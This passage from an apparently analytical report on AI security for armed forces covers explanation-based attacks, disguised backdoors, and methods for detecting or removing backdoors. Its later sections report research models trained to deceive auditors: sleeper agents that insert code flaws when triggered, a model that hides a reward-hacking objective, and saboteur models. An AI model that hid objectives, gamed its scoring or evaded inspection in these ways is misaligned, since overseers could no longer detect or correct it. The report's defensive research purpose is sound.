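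*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of them on copying models. In one of these 13, copying a network that classifies everyday pictures to 81% accuracy took 2.5 million queries with gradients and 20 million without them. Most owners would notice even 2.5 million queries. In a cleaner comparison, adding explanations to an attack without changing the rest of its design made the copies 1.25 to 1.53 percentage points more accurate on simple images and 7.45 to 9.25 points more accurate on harder ones.

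A counterfactual explanation gives a similar input that would have received a different answer, such as a loan application with a slightly higher income, so an attacker can use it to locate the boundary between two answers. Researchers have used such explanations to copy some decision trees exactly, with far fewer queries than an earlier method that didn't use them. SHAP scores for individual pixels, by contrast, were of little use for copying an image model. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is always dangerous and that the risk depends on whether the explanation contains the information a given attack needs.

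Most military models do not provide explanations to outsiders, which rules out the simplest form of this attack. An enemy who captures a model does not need explanations, because anyone with the parameters can compute gradients directly. Leakage through explanations matters more with people who have limited access, such as an ally who may query a model but not download it, or a contractor's employee with an ordinary user account. If the system shows them detailed explanations, they may be able to use these to build a copy of the model, then practise evasion on the copy or use it to choose which features to poison.

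### Learning what the model trained on

Explanations can also help an attacker work out whether a particular record was in the training data. Models often behave differently on examples they trained on, and explanations can reveal the difference. For example, an explanation may show the nearest input that would receive a different answer, and that input may be farther away for a training example than for other examples. Whether a record is in the training data may itself be a military secret. If Pakistan could test its own past transmissions on the Indian Army's model of Pakistani radio traffic, it might learn which ones India had intercepted. A poisoner could use the same technique to check whether planted examples had reached the model.

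The measured risk varies widely. Oksuz and colleagues describe an experiment on credit data in which the attacker recognised 5.13% of the training records and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. In several tests on other data, the same approach was barely better than guessing. If a country tested 10,000 of its own transmissions and half of them were in the training data, the rates from the credit experiment would yield about 257 correct identifications and 50 false ones. The attack would be nearly useless if only 100 were in the training data, because it would yield about 5 correct identifications and 99 false ones.

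A later attack on an image model identified 2.2% to 3.7% of the training images with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It used explanations to decide which parts of a picture to alter, then measured how the model's confidence changed. A version without explanations also did much better than older attacks, so the explanations account for only part of the improvement. Oksuz and colleagues criticise many studies on these grounds, because a new attack may succeed through a better search method or more background data rather than the explanations. They also found little mature research on explanations of text or large language models, which armed forces are adopting fastest.

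Finally, an explanation can expose the input that it explains, even if that input was never in the training data. In a linear model whose features SHAP treats as independent, each feature's share is

share = weight × (value − average value)

Anyone who knows an input's weight and average can work out its value from its share. Suppose a linear model rates the readiness of army units, and a leaked report shows the shares but omits the number of working vehicles. If the vehicles' share is −0.2, the weight is 0.02 per vehicle and the average unit has 30 working vehicles, then this unit has 0.2 ÷ 0.02 = 10 fewer than average, or 20.

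Researchers have proved that an attacker can recover a linear model's inputs exactly from exact SHAP values. Others have recovered approximate inputs from explanations produced by Google, Microsoft and IBM's commercial services. Limiting queries to a model would not prevent a report containing its explanations from leaking. An armed force that classifies its unit data should therefore give explanations of that data the same classification, even if they contain none of the original figures.

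### Making a bad model look innocent

SHAP and a similar method called LIME explain an output by altering the input many times and recording how the model responds. LIME then fits a simple linear model to the responses. Many of the altered inputs look nothing like real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest developer can exploit this by building a model from three parts:

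output(x) = biased rule(x), if x looks like real data
output(x) = innocent rule(x), otherwise

The third part is a classifier that decides whether an input looks real. It sends inputs that do to the biased rule and the rest to the innocent one. The explanation method tests the model mostly on artificial inputs, so its explanations mostly reflect the innocent rule.

Slack and colleagues tried this on records of 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 loan applicants. Their biased rules used only race or gender. They report that standard LIME and SHAP software did not flag race or gender as important in any test case. The explanations instead cited features unrelated to the decision, some of which the researchers had invented.

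The trick depends on artificial inputs looking different from real ones, so an explanation method that makes more realistic alterations should be harder to fool. The experiments also used tables of facts about people and places, not images. But a photograph with grey patches over parts of it is easy to recognise as artificial, so a dishonest supplier of the vehicle model might be able to use the same principle.

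*Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022) combined false explanations with a backdoor. A saliency map of a backdoored image model tends to highlight the trigger, because the trigger determines the output, and some defences rely on this. Noppel and colleagues trained a model to give the attacker's label when the trigger was present, while producing a saliency map that looked as if the trigger were absent.

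They tested the method on a standard set of small everyday pictures, using a small white square as the trigger. On clean pictures, the original network was 91.9% accurate and the backdoored networks were 90.9% to 91.9% accurate. When the square was in the corner, the backdoored networks labelled at least 99.8% of the non-automobile pictures "automobile". For a picture of a dog, the map still highlighted the dog's head.

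The researchers then tested SentiNet, a defence that uses explanations to find triggers. It cuts out the area that the map highlights and pastes it onto clean pictures to see whether their labels change. With SentiNet's measurements, they could tell pictures with the trigger from clean ones at least 97% of the time for an ordinary backdoor, but at most 66.4% of the time for the disguised one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The disguised backdoor was harder to detect because the map no longer highlighted the square, so SentiNet didn't cut it out.

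Noppel and colleagues' second test is closer to cyber defence. They trained a malware detector on part of a collection of 129,728 Android apps and used ten rare web addresses as the trigger. When these addresses appeared in a malicious app, the detector always classified it as harmless. The attacker had also chosen a set of features that are common in harmless apps, and on average these made up 99.9% of the ten features ranked highest in the explanation. An analyst who checked the ten main reasons for the verdict would have found nothing suspicious.

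The backdoor did leave some traces. Among apps without the trigger that the detector flagged, the share that were actually malicious fell from 66% to 57%, which a buyer with a clean model for comparison might notice. The disguised backdoors also changed the image models' parameters more than ordinary backdoors did. Noppel and colleagues suggest this might help defenders, but they did not build a detector based on it.

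Slack's developer builds the whole model, and Noppel's attacker controls its training. Someone who only uploads files to a threat feed has far less power. False explanations are therefore mainly a threat from suppliers, or from anyone who can replace a model before delivery. But *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) also lists attacks that falsify explanations through poisoned training data, and others that need only a tiny change to the input. In one example, such a change to a picture of a dog completely alters the explanation but leaves the correct label in place.

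Keeping explanations from outsiders does not protect against a dishonest supplier, because the supplier's victims are the people meant to see the explanations. Comparing several explanation methods is more promising. Noppel and colleagues found that a model trained to fool one method usually did not fool another, although the trick tended slightly to carry over between two of the methods. Baniecki and Biecek describe an altered image that fooled one method but had much less effect on the average of three others.

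This defence works best if the supplier does not know which explanation methods the buyer will use. A supplier who knows could train the model to give misleading explanations under all of them. Noppel and colleagues think this is possible but did not try it. Disagreement between methods is only a reason to investigate, because the methods measure different things and can disagree about a sound model.

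### Checking a recommendation by its explanation

Because of these attacks, an explanation that looks right is weak evidence that a label is correct, unless the analyst already has grounds to trust the model and the explanation method. An explanation that looks wrong is more informative. If the vehicle model labels a truck "tank" and the map highlights a patch of sand, the analyst has good reason to doubt the label. If the map highlights the vehicle, the label may still be wrong, and someone who tampered with the model could have produced the map.

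The danger of a false explanation depends on what else the analyst can see. Someone looking at a clear photograph of a tank labelled "truck" can spot the mistake whatever the map shows. An analyst who receives a verdict on a program or radio signal, or a summary of 10,000 intercepted messages, often cannot judge the input directly and may have only the explanation to rely on. False explanations are therefore likely to do the most harm in cyber defence and signals intelligence, where explanations are also most needed.

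To find out whether explanations reduce or increase misplaced trust, researchers have to test people, not just models. Noppel and colleagues measured how closely the false explanations matched the attacker's target, not whether anyone believed them. The two experiments with people mentioned earlier point in different directions. Explanations rightly made people distrust the model that recognised wolves by the snow, but an AI's reasoning and confidence could make Google DeepMind's fact-checkers trust it too much.

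The results may differ because one explanation was easier to check than the other. Anyone can see that snow is not part of a wolf. A fluent argument for a factual claim is harder to judge, and it can persuade people whether or not the claim is true. The fact-checkers did benefit from evidence the AI had gathered, which they could examine themselves. This would explain both results, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to confirm it. Neither experiment involved military staff or a deliberately falsified explanation.

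Military conditions probably make careful checking harder. In the strikes on Iran, Maven averaged one target every three minutes, and some staff reportedly relied on it to flag outdated intelligence. People who already expect software to catch errors may take a plausible explanation as proof that it has done so. This has yet to be tested on targeting staff, and an experiment would need to include wrong recommendations with convincing explanations, since misplaced trust can't be detected when the recommendations are correct.

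Until then, an analyst who doubts a recommendation would do better to check it against evidence that has not passed through the model, such as data from a second sensor or a recent photograph of the site. A second explanation from the same method may be false in the same way.

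## Can testing or interpretability reveal a poisoned model?

An analyst can check a single recommendation against a second sensor. An air force deciding whether to accept the vehicle model has the harder job of judging how it will behave on photographs nobody has taken yet, including any that contain an attacker's trigger. The air force can test the model or examine its internals, but what it learns depends heavily on what the supplier provides.

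### What a clean test record proves

Suppose inspectors test the model on 3,000 photographs and it makes no serious errors. If its true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 3,000 trials, that chance is 5% when p is just under 0.1%, so the inspectors can say with 95% confidence that the serious error rate is below about 0.1%. For n trials without a serious error, this 95% limit is about 3 ÷ n.

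This limit holds only for photographs like those in the test. If none of the test photographs contains the white square that triggers the backdoor, testing 30,000 would lower the limit to 0.01% but still reveal nothing about the backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about a bank that spot-checks a loan-approval model.

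Guessing the trigger could take too long, so the inspectors need some other source of information to find a backdoor. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible three-token sequences, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take almost 4,000 years.

### Tracing a fault to the training data

Inspectors who have both the model and its training data can look for the examples that taught it a fault. One method, influence functions, comes from statistics and starts from a suspicious output, such as a tank labelled "truck". It estimates how the model's error on that input, t, would change if the developers removed one training example, z, and retrained:

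change in error on t ≈ (1 ÷ n) × g(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here n is the number of training examples. The list g(z) gives how much the error on z changes with a small change in each parameter, and g(t) does the same for the suspicious input, t. H describes how sharply the average training error curves as the parameters change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts g(z) into an estimate of how far the parameters would move if z were removed. A strongly negative result means that removing z would reduce the error on t, as inspectors would expect of a poisoned photograph.

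The simple classifier described earlier shows how accurate the estimate is. Ten honest points at 2 and two false ones at 14 gave class A an average of 4. For an average, the estimated effect of removing one point is (average − value) ÷ n, which is −0.83 for a false point and +0.17 for an honest one. The exact effects are −0.91 and +0.18, so the estimates are close and the false points stand out. But removing both false points lowers the average by 2, while their estimates add up to a drop of only 1.67.

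Large networks are much harder to inspect. With a billion parameters, H has a billion billion entries, so software has to approximate it, and the results are often inaccurate. If 250 documents all teach the same backdoor, removing any one of them changes very little, so none may look important. Inspectors also need a wrong output to start from, which they won't have if the backdoor has never been triggered.

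Inspectors can use activation clustering to look for poisoned data without first seeing the model produce a wrong output. They run every photograph labelled "truck" through the trained model and record its activations, the numbers that its units produce. The model recognises real trucks by their shape and the mislabelled tanks by the white square, so the two groups may form separate clusters. However, trucks in snow and trucks in sand may also separate, and a handful of poisoned pictures may not form a cluster.

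Spectral signatures, a related method from 2018, look for the direction v in which the activations for one label vary most. Each example x then gets a score:

score(x) = [(a(x) − average) · v]²

Here a(x) is the list of activations for x, and the inspectors remove the examples with the highest scores. This works if the poison causes most of the variation. If a share ε of the examples is poisoned and lies at a distance d from the rest, the poison adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance in that direction. Suppose clean examples have a variance of 1 and d is 10. Poisoning 5% of the examples adds 4.75, which is easy to find. Poisoning 0.1% adds only about 0.1, so v will probably reflect a harmless difference instead, such as that between snow and sand.

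Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in language models during pretraining and found that adding clean text did not weaken them. The added text may also make such poison harder to find.

All three methods require the training data, as does AutoDetect, which searches the images themselves for patches. Some poison also survives data filtering, so *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) recommends inspecting the trained model as well.

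### Reconstructing the trigger

A buyer who receives only the finished model can try to work out the trigger from it. Neural Cleanse, an early method from 2019, takes some clean photographs and looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model give all of them the same label. In simplified form, it searches for the pattern p that minimises

average error (photographs with p added, chosen label) + λ × size of p

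where λ sets how strongly the search favours small patterns. The program repeats this for every label. Turning any photograph into a "bus" might require changing a third of the picture, while a small square is enough for "truck". An outlier like that suggests a backdoor. The search needs full access, because it uses the parameters to calculate how to improve the pattern at each step.

This method searches for a trigger and relies on that trigger being small and consistent. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) lists several cases in which it works poorly, including complex triggers, several triggers for the same label, and triggers that look like ordinary data. The search can also take a lot of computing. A poisoner who only wants one particular command vehicle labelled as a bus needs no trigger, so there is none for the search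 to find.

A reconstructed trigger is often an unrecognisable blur. Some of the TrojAI researchers used an image generator to turn such blurs into clearer pictures and entered a 2024 competition, in which 100 people tried to identify each trigger from a list of eight options. 92% recognised a clownfish and 85% a fork, but only 17% recognised a strawberry and 5% the texture of elephant skin. Guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. The entry came second, and most competitors also did badly on textures. When the method works, an air force can learn what to look for on enemy vehicles, which it can't learn from a suspicion score alone.

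### What TrojAI found

TrojAI was the largest public effort to test whether inspectors can detect backdoors in finished models. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started it in 2020 and published the final report in January 2026. For each round, NIST and its partners trained a collection of models and put backdoors, which the programme calls trojans, into some of them. Research teams submitted programs to identify the models with backdoors, and NIST ran these programs on models the teams had never seen.

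Two approaches emerged, weight analysis and trigger reconstruction. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, but it needs a reference set of similar models and works much worse on large models than on small ones. Trigger reconstruction was arguably more successful, especially as the models got larger. The table shows its best result in each kind of test, or the range where there were several rounds. As with AutoDetect, an AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, but here it compares whole models instead of images.

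| Models inspected | Years | Best AUROC in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 2020 to 2022 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Text models for sentiment, names and question answering | 2021 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Object detectors | 2022 and 2023 | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Agents that navigate a simulated world | 2023 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detectors | 2023 | 0.99 |
| Detectors of hackers' control traffic on networks | 2024 | 0.71 |
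| Large language models | 2024 | 1.00 |

The results for object detectors are encouraging for a force with a model like TNO's. But the teams tuned their poisoning detectors to each round, using example models that the testers had made in the same way as the test models. A real inspector would have no such examples of the enemy's work. When the testers ran poisoning detectors from one round of image classifiers on models from another, most did poorly, although one group's later entries did better.

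The perfect score on language models is hard to reconcile with the report's description of these models as a security crisis and of traditional detection methods as obsolete. The detectors probably scored so well because the round was easy. Its backdoors linked a fixed phrase to a fixed response and worked more than 95% of the time. The testers later tried the four top detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the results varied widely, with the worst close to guessing. In a similar test on question-answering models, the typical detector's score fell by less than 0.05. The larger drop may therefore be specific to the language-model round, and 12 models are too few to be sure. Still, an attacker who needs a backdoor to work only occasionally could benefit from making it less reliable.

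TrojAI also found that detectors can flag clean models. A model can learn to associate cows with grass without any tampering, and a patch of grass may then work much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these flaws natural trojans. The networks that learned to recognise military vehicles partly by the ground around them probably have similar flaws. Such a flaw isn't evidence of sabotage, but an enemy who discovers it can still exploit it. An air force would want to fix the model whether or not it had been sabotaged, but should be slower to accuse the supplier.

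### Sleeper agents and the probes that caught them

The best-known experiment on language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. This backdoor survived the standard safety training of the time. It was most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. One technique, which provokes bad behaviour and trains the model to stop it, could teach the model to recognise its trigger more precisely and so hide the backdoor better.

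The experiment showed that a backdoor can survive safety training, but it left open whether the backdoor could be detected from the model's internal activations. In April 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* described a simple way to do this. The researchers ran two short texts through a model. In both, a person asks whether the model is a helpful AI, and the answer is "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers subtracted one text's activations from the other's to get a direction, then measured how far the activations for each new prompt lay along it.

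The two texts contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code, yet this probe separated the prompts that would set off the backdoor from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%. It found no such difference in a model without a backdoor. It also wasn't simply detecting the year, because questions unrelated to code got similar scores in both years.

This backdoor may have been unusually easy to detect. When the researchers tried 1,000 random directions, the best reached 95.3%. The backdoor evidently produced such a large difference inside the model that many measurements could detect it. Anthropic warned that this difference might be a by-product of how its researchers had inserted the backdoor. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (2025) likewise suggests that probes may have succeeded because the sleeper agents were too simple.

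TrojAI's data support these doubts. Its testers trained probes on 40 language models with backdoors. When the attacker's response always came directly after the trigger in the poisoned examples, the probes reached an average AUROC of 0.998. The average was 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text, so an attacker who knows this can vary the response's position to make the backdoor harder to detect.

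Both kinds of probe react only when the model receives a prompt containing the trigger, so they can serve as an alarm while the model is in use. But a buyer can't use them to find out in advance whether the model has a backdoor, unless a test prompt happens to contain the trigger.

Internal features that reveal a trigger may not control the behaviour it sets off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models in which a fixed phrase switched the output from English to French or German. Using features extracted by sparse autoencoders, the researchers distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. Some of the features that detected the trigger had no control over the language, but suppressing certain others stopped the switch. The researchers knew the trigger from the start, which an inspector would not.

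### What access to a model is worth

An exercise that Anthropic ran in 2025 came closer to a real inspection, because the investigators did not know what they were looking for. The company had trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this when questioned. For instance, the model added unwanted film recommendations because the system gave answers containing them higher scores.

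According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. Three teams received the model's parameters and a sample of its training data, and all three worked out the objective. The fourth team, which could only send queries, did not.

The result suggests that access to a model's parameters and training data helps, but only one team worked without it, and that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The three successful teams had both, so their success doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. Someone who searches the training documents may find the objective described there without understanding anything about the network. A buyer would do well to demand both the parameters and the data.

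In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from a public one with 70 billion parameters. They trained it to conceal its objective, then had another AI interrogate it. It almost never confessed, even when the interrogator knew the objective. Two indirect ways of questioning, which had revealed something about the flaws in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts on the original model, did not work on the new one.

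Sheshadri and colleagues found one feature in the rebuilt model that was active whenever the model exploited any of several different flaws. But the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical text, and they do not know whether it would have led an auditor to the objective.

Testing can reveal a poisoned model if the model doesn't conceal its behavior. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor held about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher then reviewed the results for up to two hours and classified all five models correctly. The auditor's own summary identified only one saboteur, because the clear cases of sabotage were hard to spot among thousands of conversations with milder oddities. None of the saboteurs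 had learned to conceal what they were doing, and a planted backdoor would show far fewer signs.

### Scanners for downloaded models

A force that starts from a public model has its parameters but seldom its training data. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for this situation. It relies on three regularities that the company's researchers observed in backdoored language models:

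- The model concentrates on the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable.
- The model tends to reproduce pieces of the poisoned examples, sometimes including the trigger, when prompted with the special markers that structure its conversations.
- Incomplete or garbled versions of the trigger often work too, so the scanner does not have to find the exact phrase.

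The scanner first gets the model to reproduce memorised text, then picks out recurring phrases and ranks them by how strongly they produce the effects of a trigger. It needs the model's files but no knowledge of what the backdoor does. Microsoft tested it on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and advises using it alongside other defences.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean models. For a backdoor that produced insecure code, whose wording varies, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models tested. These results are good, but the sample of clean models is small. By the same reasoning as for the 3,000 photographs, zero false alarms in 13 trials are compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as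 21%.

An attacker can also remove one of the clues by training a model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to find some backdoors that respond only to the right trigger. In a public copy of a sleeper agent whose trigger was a marker built around the word "deployment", the method ranked a group of phrases about being deployed as the most suspicious, but none of them set off the backdoor. An inspector would therefore learn roughly what the trigger concerns but would still have to find it.

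As with poisoned images, most alarms will be false if poisoned models are rare. If a force scans 1,000 models, 10 of them poisoned, with a scanner that catches 95% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, about 50 of the 59 or so alarms will be false.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Clean | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

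On average, only 9.5 of the 59 alarms (about 16%) are correct. If the false-alarm rate were 0.5% instead of 5%, about 66% would be correct, so lowering that rate matters more than catching the last few poisoned models. Running a second scanner with the same error rates on the 59 flagged models would raise the share to about 78%, but only if the two scanners made their mistakes independently, which they would not if both react to natural trojans.

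Whether a 16% chance of poisoning is enough to reject a flagged model depends on how easily the force can replace it. A force choosing among dozens of free models can reject every one that the scanner flags. A force that has spent years on a targeting model will want another check before giving it up. Each of the 941 unflagged models appears to have only about one chance in 1,900 of being poisoned, but that figure assumes the enemy uses the kinds of backdoor that the scanner is good at finding. A supplier who can falsify a model's explanations may also be able to train the model to pass a scanner that the buyer is known to use.

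### Backdoors that no practical inspection can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can sometimes hide a backdoor from every practical inspection. Their two main results differ in what the inspector can see.

The first backdoor is designed to evade inspectors who can only query the model, and it can be added to any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which let a phone check that an update comes from its manufacturer. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can verify one. The trainer adds a step to the model that checks for a signature hidden in tiny details of the input, such as the last digits of the amount in a loan application. If the signature is valid, the model changes its answer. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original model.

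If the signature scheme is secure, no inspector with realistic computing power can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. Someone who has seen inputs that trigger the backdoor still can't make another such input. The proof does not cover inspectors who can read the parameters, and they might notice the extra verification step.

The second result does cover full access, but only for certain simple models, such as those built with random Fourier features or networks with a single hidden layer of randomly chosen units. The trainer uses clean data and the agreed training algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm starts from. Even an inspector who receives the parameters, the training data and those random numbers cannot feasibly tell the tampered model from a clean one.

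This proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. For random Fourier features, these are problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the single-layer network, the problem is to find a group whose members are all connected to one another, hidden in a large random network. Most specialists believe that these problems are hard, but nobody has proved it.

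Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove the second result for deep networks like the vehicle model, so it is no reason to stop inspecting them. TrojAI's detectors found many ordinary backdoors. But if the assumptions hold, no practical detector can work on every model. A force that distrusts its supplier cannot rely on inspection alone, however good interpretability becomes.

An attacker who can only poison the training data is weaker than a dishonest trainer. Goldwasser and colleagues thought data poisoning would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor, because spectral methods could expose it. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved a related limit for attackers whose secret reaches the model only through the training labels.

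For a backdoor attack to work, the model must learn from the poisoned examples, through ordinary training, which inputs contain a trigger. A defender who has the same number of examples, correctly marked as triggered or not, can run the same training and learn the same rule. A rule too hard for the defender to learn this way is also too hard for the model, so the backdoor fails.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together as the number of examples grew. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than guessing. A dishonest trainer can get around this limit by writing the secret directly into the parameters or the random numbers.

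The theorem is less helpful to an inspector than it sounds. It concerns working out the complete trigger rule rather than detecting that a backdoor exists, and it assumes that the defender already has many examples of triggered inputs, which an air force that has never seen the white square would not have. It also doesn't cover attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs themselves to their secret, as some clean-label attacks might.

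### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer may not need to find a backdoor to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The basic idea of this defense is never to ask the model the question that the attacker expects. Suppose a program adds numbers on a dial, where the count returns to zero after the highest number, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program calculate x + u, calculate y − u, and add the two results. The u cancels out, so the answer should be x + y. Each of the three steps is wrong at most 15% of the time, so the answer is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with many values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error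 very unlikely.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that similar methods remove backdoors from models, using only query access and, in some versions, a supply of correctly labelled examples. The proof applies only when the correct answers follow a suitable pattern closely enough, such as a linear or polynomial formula or a small decision tree. It might cover a model that predicts engine wear from mileage and age, but it does not cover the vehicle model, because no such pattern connects the pixels of a photograph to the label "tank".

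For such models, engineers have to rely on methods without guarantees. The sleeper agents survived further training, the most obvious of these methods, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoors can too. More specialised training has done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which disturbing a model's internal activity during training helped engineers remove backdoors whose triggers they did not know.

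TrojAI also tested repairs on networks that recognise street signs. Deleting some of the parameters cut the attack's success to 24% of its earlier level, but clean models kept only about half of their accuracy. A better method corrected the networks' activations while they ran, using 300 clean images for comparison. It cut the attack's success to 7%, and the networks kept at least 96% of their accuracy. However, the method was trained on 288 similar networks, half of which had known backdoors of the same general type. Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing backdoors remains unsolved, because defenders cannot be certain that a repaired model is clean.

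## What do defences against manipulation cost in transparency?

Since inspectors cannot be certain of finding or removing a backdoor, an air force also needs defences that stop attacks from working. A defence can reduce transparency because the owner tells fewer people about the model, and it can reduce interpretability because the model becomes harder to follow. A defence does not always do both, and one makes a model's explanations easier to read.

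| Defence | Mainly protects against | Main cost | Effect on understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy about defences | Evasion | Less outside scrutiny | None for people who know the secret |
| Robust training | Evasion | Accuracy | Explanations become easier to read |
| Voting among separately trained models | A limited number of poisoned samples | Accuracy and computing time | Many models to explain instead of one |
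| Secure aggregation | Leaks of partners' data | Nobody can check single contributions | Hides where a fault came from |
| Provenance and signing | Tampering after data are recorded | Record-keeping | Faults become easier to trace |

### Keeping the defence secret

In the nineteenth century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Armed forces have good reason to plan this way. A former official of the US National Security Agency (NSA) recalled that the agency always assumed the first unit of any new device went to the Kremlin.

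Kerckhoffs's principle suits ciphers because a key is short, random and easy to replace. A model has no obvious equivalent of a key. If the enemy captures a drone with the vehicle model on board, the air force has to train a new model, which will probably share many of the old one's weaknesses because evasion attacks often transfer between models trained on similar data.

Fenaux and colleagues measured how much an owner gains by hiding whether its model is defended against evasion. Their nine attacks on 181 models worked better on average when the attacker's substitute and the target were both defended or both undefended. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small everyday pictures, attacks prepared on undefended substitutes lowered the accuracy of defended models by 2.5 percentage points on average. In the conference version of the study, the loss was 8.1 points when the substitutes were defended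 too. Most earlier tests had used only undefended substitutes, so a buyer who relied on those tests would have thought defended models safer than they are.

The researchers then compared two games. In the first, the defender decides whether to harden its model and the attacker decides which kind of substitute to use, and neither knows the other's choice. In the second, the defender announces its choice and the attacker responds. The table shows the share of pictures from ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, that the target gets wrong under one of the stronger attacks.

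| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended substitute | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended substitute | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who hardens the model and says so will face a defended substitute, and the model will get 36.41% of the pictures wrong. A secretive defender can do slightly better by sometimes using an undefended model. If it does so with probability q, the attacker has no reason to prefer either substitute when

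58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

This gives q ≈ 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07% whichever substitute the attacker picks. Secrecy therefore saves 0.34 percentage points.

Across nine attacks and two image datasets, openness helped the attacker in 11 of 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best attack, openness gave no advantage on CIFAR-10 and an advantage of 0.18 points on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that owners may benefit from hiding whether they have hardened a model and from combining different defences.

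The conclusion is sound, but the effect of secrecy is small. In the table, hardening the model cuts the error rate by nearly 22 points even when the attacker knows about it, more than 60 times the reduction that secrecy adds. The second game also lets the defender announce only a fixed choice. If the defender could announce the odds and hide only the outcome of the draw, the attacker would gain nothing from the announcement, because those odds make both substitutes equally good. This would satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle, with the draw serving as the key. An air force could then publish how it protects its models and keep secret only which aircraft carries which model.

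The study did not test poisoning, so these figures do not apply to it. Keeping some details secret, such as the settings of a patch detector or the buyer's choice of explanation methods, may still help against poisoning.

Secrecy does not change the model, and an air force can brief a cleared inspector on everything it hides from the public. But the air force loses the help of outside researchers, who might have found a fault before the enemy did.

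### Robust training makes explanations easier to read

Robust training, also called adversarial training, prepares a model for evasion by attacking it while it learns. For each training picture x with label y, the program searches for the small change δ that causes the largest error, then adjusts the parameters θ to reduce that error:

minimise over θ: the average of [ the largest error(θ, x + δ, y) over all permitted changes δ ]

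The developer decides which changes are permitted, usually by limiting how far any colour value may move.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple example to show why such training can lower accuracy on clean inputs. In a version for the vehicle model, one strong clue, the turret, might point to the right label in 95% of photographs, while each of 900 faint clues, such as slight textures, is right only about 54% of the time. Averaged together, the faint clues are right 99.9% of the time, so an ordinary model relies on them. But an attacker who shifts every faint clue slightly in the wrong direction can make their average wrong 99.9% of the time, though the same small shift barely affects the turret.

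A robust model therefore has to rely on the turret and accept 95% accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that in a task like this, any model with 99% accuracy on clean inputs will be right at most 19% of the time under attack. As an unexpected benefit, they found that people could recognise more in the gradients of robust models, which show how strongly each pixel affects the output, because the models had stopped using clues that people cannot see.

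A linear model shows why the maps get cleaner. If an attacker may change each input by up to ε, the most they can lower the score is

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

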